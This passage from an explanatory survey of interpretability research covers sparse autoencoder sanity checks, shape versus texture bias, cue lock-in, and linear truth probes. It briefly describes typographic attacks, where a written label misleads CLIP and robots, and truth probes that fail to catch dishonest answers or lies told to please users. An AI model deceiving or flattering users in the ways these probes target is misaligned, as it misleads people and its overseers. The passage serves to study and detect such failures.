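Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. Their measure, entropy, is higher when the spread is wider, and uses the same formula that Harrasse and colleagues applied to languages. Entropy rose with depth in trained models but not in random ones, where it was usually lower. It is a rough measure of abstraction, because a feature can respond to many unrelated tokens, but the difference does show that trained networks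 contain something the readability score doesn't capture.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Another way to test the scores is to randomise the dictionary but leave the network unchanged. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), after first testing SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. Each vector in that data had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 true features. The SAEs had the right number of features and the right sparsity.

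In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the vectors, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three, including the Matryoshka SAE, recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. With the frequencies the researchers chose, the most common 7% of features account for about half of all activity, so a dictionary can rebuild much of the data while missing most of the concepts. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another design found 3 of the 3,200.

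For real networks, where nobody knows the true features, they compared trained SAEs with partly random ones. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder contains the features' directions. They either fixed one of these at random values or required each decoder direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table shows results for one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

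| Dictionary | Variance explained | Reading a concept from one feature | From five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The editing test replaces selected features of one word with those of another, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that people there speak French. On automated readability, the near-random decoder scored 0.87 and the trained SAE scored 0.90. The headline comparisons use the best baseline for each task, which scored 0.69 against the trained SAE's 0.72 for reading concepts and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on all the tests.

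The baselines are also only partly random. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to that start. Random directions in a space this large are nearly at right angles to each other, so even the restricted decoder can learn a great deal. The readability score depends on when a feature is active, and both decoder baselines left the encoder free to learn this. With a random encoder, only about 30% of the features had a readability score above 0.7.

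Still, a dictionary can get some of the high scores without recovering the network's true features. Among more than 70,000 features, one is likely to correlate with a given concept by chance. In the editing test, the researchers train a mask to select which features to replace, and this can produce a useful combination even if no single feature has a clear meaning.

The differences are small but mostly favour fully trained SAEs. Across several layers, models and designs, these were significantly better at rebuilding vectors in all 30 comparisons, at reading concepts in 21, and at editing in 20. Korznikov and colleagues also found that in SAEs for CLIP, some trained features had a clearer subject than random ones, but many in the middle layers were ambiguous.

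### Testing features on new examples

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test whether a feature is active on new texts that resemble texts known to activate it. They give a language model 15 short texts that activate the feature and ask it to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. If a "watermelon" feature is active on seven of ten new sentences about watermelons, its sensitivity is 0.7. No one has to describe the feature first, so a poor description can't lower the score.

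They applied this to a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most of the features they could test had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 with readability scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. To check whether the new texts were poor examples, people rated some that had failed to activate their features, without being told which texts had failed. The raters judged 79% of these indistinguishable from the known examples, close to the 83% for real texts that did activate the features.

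Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Matryoshka SAEs showed a similar decline, so reducing absorption hasn't solved the problem. The averages may be too high, because the method excludes rare features and those that need a long context. It excluded as many as 79% of features in the million-feature dictionaries.

A feature with low sensitivity can be inactive even when evidence for its concept is present, so it is poorly tied to the input. But a highly sensitive feature may also be active when that evidence is absent. For example, an "owl" feature that responds to every mention of an animal would pass a sensitivity test. A fuller test would also include near misses, such as texts about hawks.

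### Which uses survive

Defenders of SAEs reply that these are problems with particular training methods and scores. Bussmann and colleagues note that a simple change to training greatly reduced failures that had seemed fundamental. Heap and colleagues say their results don't imply that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained networks. They add that an SAE may correctly describe the simple processing that a random network does. Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs". These replies are reasonable, but each study must still show that its features are more than a random control would produce.

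SAEs remain useful for suggesting hypotheses. A researcher who doesn't know what to look for can use a dictionary to find unexpected patterns in a model or a collection of texts, then check them by other means. A misleading feature at this stage wastes time but doesn't have to affect the conclusion.

Sparse dictionaries also remain useful for changing a network when the result can be measured directly. In the vision transformer that relied on graffiti to recognise freight cars, switching off such misleading features made it better at distinguishing real objects from cues that appeared without them. This improvement is useful even if the dictionary's features don't match the network's own units. It doesn't show that they match, because partly random dictionaries also allow successful edits.

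Claims about how a network works need interventions in the original network and controls with equally active features. The experiment on "short" is a good example to follow because it used a separate probe to identify the direction and showed that removing that direction eliminated the effect. The antonym swaps in Claude also tested the original network, although they needed unusually strong activations.

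Using a single feature as an alarm, for example to detect harmful requests, is much riskier. Absorption and low sensitivity can each leave the feature inactive on a harmful request, so its inactivity is weak evidence that a request is safe. If labelled examples are available, a linear probe is the obvious first choice, as the first-letter tests suggest, though it needs its own controls.

A dictionary alone is also poor evidence for a hierarchy. The network may have a bird direction even if the dictionary has no general "bird" feature, and two features that are active together may be unrelated. A more direct test would train a "bird" probe on sparrows, hawks and other birds but no owls, then check whether it classifies owls as birds. If it does, removing the probe's direction should make the network worse at answering questions that depend on an owl being a bird.

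## When a category stops following the evidence

In ordinary photographs, the right and wrong evidence for a category usually appear together. An elephant has both the outline and the skin of an elephant, so a network that responds to only one of them will still identify most elephants correctly. Researchers have to separate these cues to find out which ones the category depends on.

### Cat shapes with elephant skin

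In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues separated shape from texture with a program that repaints one picture in the style of another. One of their pictures had the outline of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant. People tended to go by shape and answer "cat", while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet tended to classify it as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that these networks are biased towards texture. This was hard to reconcile with the view that networks assemble objects from parts, and the experiment became the standard test of which cues a network relies on.

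In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion. They weakened one kind of cue at a time, rather than making cues compete, in 800 ordinary photographs from 16 categories. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into squares and shuffled them. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall outline but leaves many parts whole, while a 6 by 6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, breaks up the parts too. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, seeing each picture for a fifth of a second. The table shows what percentage of its original accuracy each kept.

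| | Outline disrupted | Parts disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

A network that relied only on fine texture should tolerate the shuffling, because each square keeps its surface pattern. But the basic ResNet-50, a convolutional network, lost almost three quarters of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it depends mainly on local shape, the contours of parts. The same architecture did much better with modern training, so convolution alone doesn't explain the weakness.

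The two designs can disagree because one measures which cue decides the answer when cues conflict, and the other measures how much worse a network performs without a cue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cat's shape adds 4 to the score for "cat", its fur adds 2, and the network needs 3 to recognise a cat. It can do without the fur but not without the shape. In the repainted picture, the outline is fainter and adds only 2, while elephant skin covers the background as well as the animal and adds 4 to "elephant". The network answers "elephant", although it depends more on shape in ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues point out that the texture in the 2019 pictures covered the background too, and carried colour and bits of contour. People also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

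Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that the shape bias score is unstable. The score is n_s/(n_s + n_t), where n_s and n_t count the answers that match the shape and the texture. A network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers therefore gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which labels are allowed. When convolutional networks could choose any ImageNet label, they averaged 4% shape answers and 21% texture answers on the 2019 pictures. When they could choose only from a few preselected labels, they averaged 20% and 30% on the same pictures. These averages give a shape bias of 0.16 with all labels and 0.40 with the preselected ones.

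Suppression has its own problem, because it doesn't weaken each cue equally. Burgert and colleagues found that the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape information, while a nearly identical smoothing filter left 52% of the texture. Shuffling also adds artificial edges. The results are good evidence against the idea that these networks classify by texture alone, but they don't establish how much weight each cue has. Convolutional networks recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures in pictures that Kim and colleagues designed to isolate one cue at a time, so they can evidently use both.

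Texture is sometimes the right evidence. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 architecture on other kinds of images and found that it relied more on colour in medical images and more on texture in aerial and satellite images. A field has no characteristic outline, so its texture may be the best evidence for identifying it.

### A label on an apple

In 2021, Goh and colleagues stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Unlike elephant skin, which is part of an elephant, the label was not part of the object. CLIP learned from captioned pictures, where a word written in the picture is often a good clue to the caption. Its ability to read text also helps it with icons that spell out their meaning.

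*SCAM* (2025), a benchmark of photographs with misleading handwritten labels, shows how much this weakness varies. The first three models in the table have the same architecture.

| Model | Accuracy without label | With misleading label |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, OpenAI's version | 99.1% | 40.1% |
| CLIP, trained on DataComp | 99.5% | 60.4% |
| CLIP, trained on part of CommonPool | 99.4% | 74.9% |
| SigLIP, a related model from Google | 99.6% | 86.5% |

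The differences among the first three must come from training. The labels affect SigLIP least of these four, but it still gets about one picture in seven wrong. Across all 99 vision-language models in the benchmark, accuracy fell by an average of 26%, according to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which studies the same attack on household robots.

Earlier work traced the effect to attention heads in CLIP's later layers. These heads carry information about written words to the class token, an extra token whose final vector represents the whole picture. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) located such heads in five versions of CLIP and suppressed them. Accuracy improved by up to 46.9% on pictures with misleading words and fell by no more than 1% on ordinary pictures. Suppressing a head adds no information about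 the apple, so the network must already have had evidence of the apple, which the word outweighed.

Models that answer questions about images inherit this weakness if they use CLIP to process the images. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that a similar intervention on the image encoders of several leading models substantially improved their answers about pictures with misleading text, so these models were still making such mistakes in 2026.

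### Removing a cue partway through the network

A misleading label can be removed from the apple before the network processes the image. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) examines what happens when the cue disappears after some of the layers have processed it.

Wang and Lu fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 12 blocks, on each of two datasets with built-in misleading cues. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and 95% of the waterbirds in the training set are on water. In UrbanCars, the background and an object near the car each match the type of car 95% of the time.

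Each test uses a pair of pictures, such as a duck on a lake and the same duck in a forest. The researchers run both through the network. At one layer, they take the vectors at the background positions in the forest run, insert them at the same positions in the lake run, and let the network finish. They measure how much of the lake's effect this removes:

W = (z_lake − z_swap) / (z_lake − z_forest),

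where each z is the score for the class that the network chose for the lake picture. Suppose that score is 8 with the lake and 5 with the forest. If a swap at an early layer lowers it to 5.3, W is 0.9, and nearly all of the lake's effect is gone. If a swap at a late layer lowers it only to 7.7, W is 0.1. Wang and Lu kept only pairs in which changing the background lowered the score by at least 0.5. They say that a cue has "locked in" at the first layer where W is 0.2 or less and remains so for three layers in a row.

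| Dataset | Network | Pairs with lock-in | Median depth of lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 61% |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 93.1% | 57% |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 66% |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 89.4% | 62% |

The researchers also measured how much of the difference between the two runs remained at the cue's original positions. In 80 to 88% of the pairs where they could compare the timing, this share had halved before lock-in. So for a while, a swap at the original positions still works even though the cue's traces are already spreading.

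The controls support this interpretation. Swapping in a background of the same type, such as another lake, didn't produce the same pattern, and neither did swapping randomly chosen positions. Enlarging the swapped region delayed lock-in but didn't prevent it. When Wang and Lu used a second method of choosing replacement backgrounds, pictures that had locked in early tended to do so again, with a rank correlation of 0.79.

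The paper's subtitle, which says that image classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed", refers to cues removed partway through the network. The classifier has no memory of an earlier picture, so if the forest replaces the lake before the first layer, the lake has no effect. W is defined by comparison with that case. When the swap happens partway through, information about the lake has already reached the positions over the duck and, in the transformer, the class token, and the swap changes neither. A standard vision transformer classifies from the class token alone, so a swap after the last block can't affect the answer, whatever the cue.

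The persistence therefore looks like the normal way a network carries information forward. In the language models that learned to link scene notes with speech, attention heads similarly carried information from BOOK to the position where the model predicted "book". Good evidence should lock in too. If the experimenters swapped out the duck's bill at a late layer, its effect would presumably also remain, but Wang and Lu studied only cues that could disappear without changing the correct answer. They define lock-in as a loss of control from the cue's original positions and do not treat it as proof that the cue's influence is irreversible. The problem is the network's initial reliance on the lake, which its training rewarded.

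Lock-in still matters for anyone interpreting or correcting a network. A late feature may be active over the duck because of the lake, so a heat map of late activations can highlight the right object even when the background is driving the activation. The layer at which a correction is made matters too. Wang and Lu trained a small additional network to choose a layer for each picture and rebuild the background vectors there without the cue. Accuracy on the hardest combination of class and background rose from 75.8% to 93.8% on Waterbirds, and from 47.7% to 77.3% on UrbanCars, where the combinations also include the nearby object. The method needs someone to mark where the cue is, and correcting one UrbanCars cue made the network noticeably more dependent on the other in 11.8% of cases.

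The original positions keep some influence after lock-in. One layer later, the rebuilt vectors still closed about 70% of the distance between the original prediction and the cue-free one, while a plain swap at that layer removes at most 20% of the cue's effect on the score. The two measures aren't identical, but the gap is large. A likely reason is that the rebuilt vectors were trained to produce the right final answer, so they can counteract the lake's influence elsewhere instead of just leaving the lake out.

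### Finding misleading cues nobody planted

Wang and Lu knew which cue to remove because the datasets' designers had put it there. In ordinary data, someone has to find such a cue first, and one way is to inspect features. This is how researchers noticed that a vision transformer used graffiti to recognise freight cars. In the doctoral thesis *Explaining Representations In Deep Neural Networks*, Bykov (2026) looks for such cues in the relationships between neurons, describes individual neurons in words, and breaks a network's decisions down into a few named concepts.

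Inspection can suggest that a network uses a misleading cue, but it can't show how much the network depends on it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) measures this with pictures in which the researchers control the object and the cue separately. A small ResNet relied mostly on the object when a background or colour was only weakly correlated with the class in training. As the correlation grew stronger, the network came to rely mostly on the misleading cue. Training methods designed to correct this worked best when the cue was easy to separate from the object, so a lake behind a duck should be easier to correct for than a tint over the whole picture.

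A network can also keep using a cue that a probe can no longer detect. In one comparison, Wang and Lu used an established method, LEACE, to erase the linear traces of the cue from the vectors at its original positions. A linear probe's accuracy at identifying the cue near the end of the network fell from 92.4% to 50.9%, about the same as guessing. Yet the predictions still differed from the cue-free ones by, on average, 28% of the original difference.

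### Truth probes and new phrasings

Language models have the same problem with cues that are harder to see. A linear probe that tells true statements from false ones may be responding to their wording. Researchers usually evaluate such a probe by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. The AUC is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for guessing, and 0 for a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one.

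Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, changed the form of statements while trying to preserve their meaning. They added typos and stray punctuation, put sentences in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. On simple statements in their original form, probes of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96. The AUC fell as the altered text became less predictable to the model. Translation lowered it sharply even though the translated text was no less predictable. The decline was similar for questions that the model could answer correctly. On one type of probe, the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, declined most steeply.

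A probe usually fails on new phrasings because it learned from the old ones. Haller and colleagues avoided this problem by training a new probe on each altered set, so their results suggest that the model itself separates true from false less clearly when the wording is unusual. Some of this loss is unsurprising, since a typo can keep the model from assembling a word and machine translation can change a statement's meaning. They didn't test natural paraphrases, which are hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning.

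When researchers keep the original probe, the failures can be much larger. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) studied models trained to give wrong answers. A direction that separated honest from dishonest answers almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.999, fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrased questions, and replacing a few words was enough to cause the drop. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe for correct answers kept an AUC of 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions, but this test was much easier because the rewording only added openings such as "To be precise" to otherwise unchanged answers.

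Testing a probe on negated statements helps show what it has learned. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple positive statements were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. One explanation is that these early layers represent whether the things mentioned go together. "Paris" goes with "France" in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first sentence is true. By the middle layers, the probes worked on negated statements too.

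Haller and colleagues found that negation didn't hurt probe performance, but they had trained new probes on the negated statements, and a new probe can learn the reversed direction. A model may have a general direction for truth even if a probe fails to transfer. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on ordinary factual statements missed lies told to please the user, but a probe trained on every type of statement and lie did well on all of them.

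### Telling a concept from its correlate

The negation test works because it breaks up two properties that usually go together. The same approach works for the imaginary owl feature from a training set in which nearly every owl sits against a night sky. It takes four kinds of picture, here with invented activations:

| | Owl | No owl |
|---|---|---|
| Night sky | 9 | 7 |
| Daylight | 3 | 1 |

Adding an owl raises the activation by 2, and changing day to night raises it by 6, so the feature mostly tracks darkness. It would still look like an excellent owl detector on the training set, because nearly all of those pictures show either owls at night, with an activation of 9, or daytime scenes without owls, with an activation of 1. Testing it on more pictures of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) accounts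 for this by defining a shortcut in terms of how a model performs when two cues point to different answers.

If every owl in the training set appears at night and every night sky has an owl in it, the labels can't show whether the network was supposed to learn to recognize owls or night skies. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) studies this situation with birds and backgrounds, and tests whether the network's own representations can be used to specify the intended property, though someone still has to decide that this property is the bird.

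The four pictures show what activates the feature. Testing whether the network uses it requires an intervention, preferably before the information has spread to other positions. The test still covers only the correlates that someone thought to vary, so a feature that passes the test for darkness might be responding to the fence posts that owls like to sit on.

Some concepts don't allow a clean version of this test. A photographer can photograph an owl in daylight, but can't photograph anger without any of its visible signs. The best available test is to vary those signs separately, with a frown on a pale face, a red face after a run, and a flame under a saucepan. A feature for anger should respond to the first but not to the other two.
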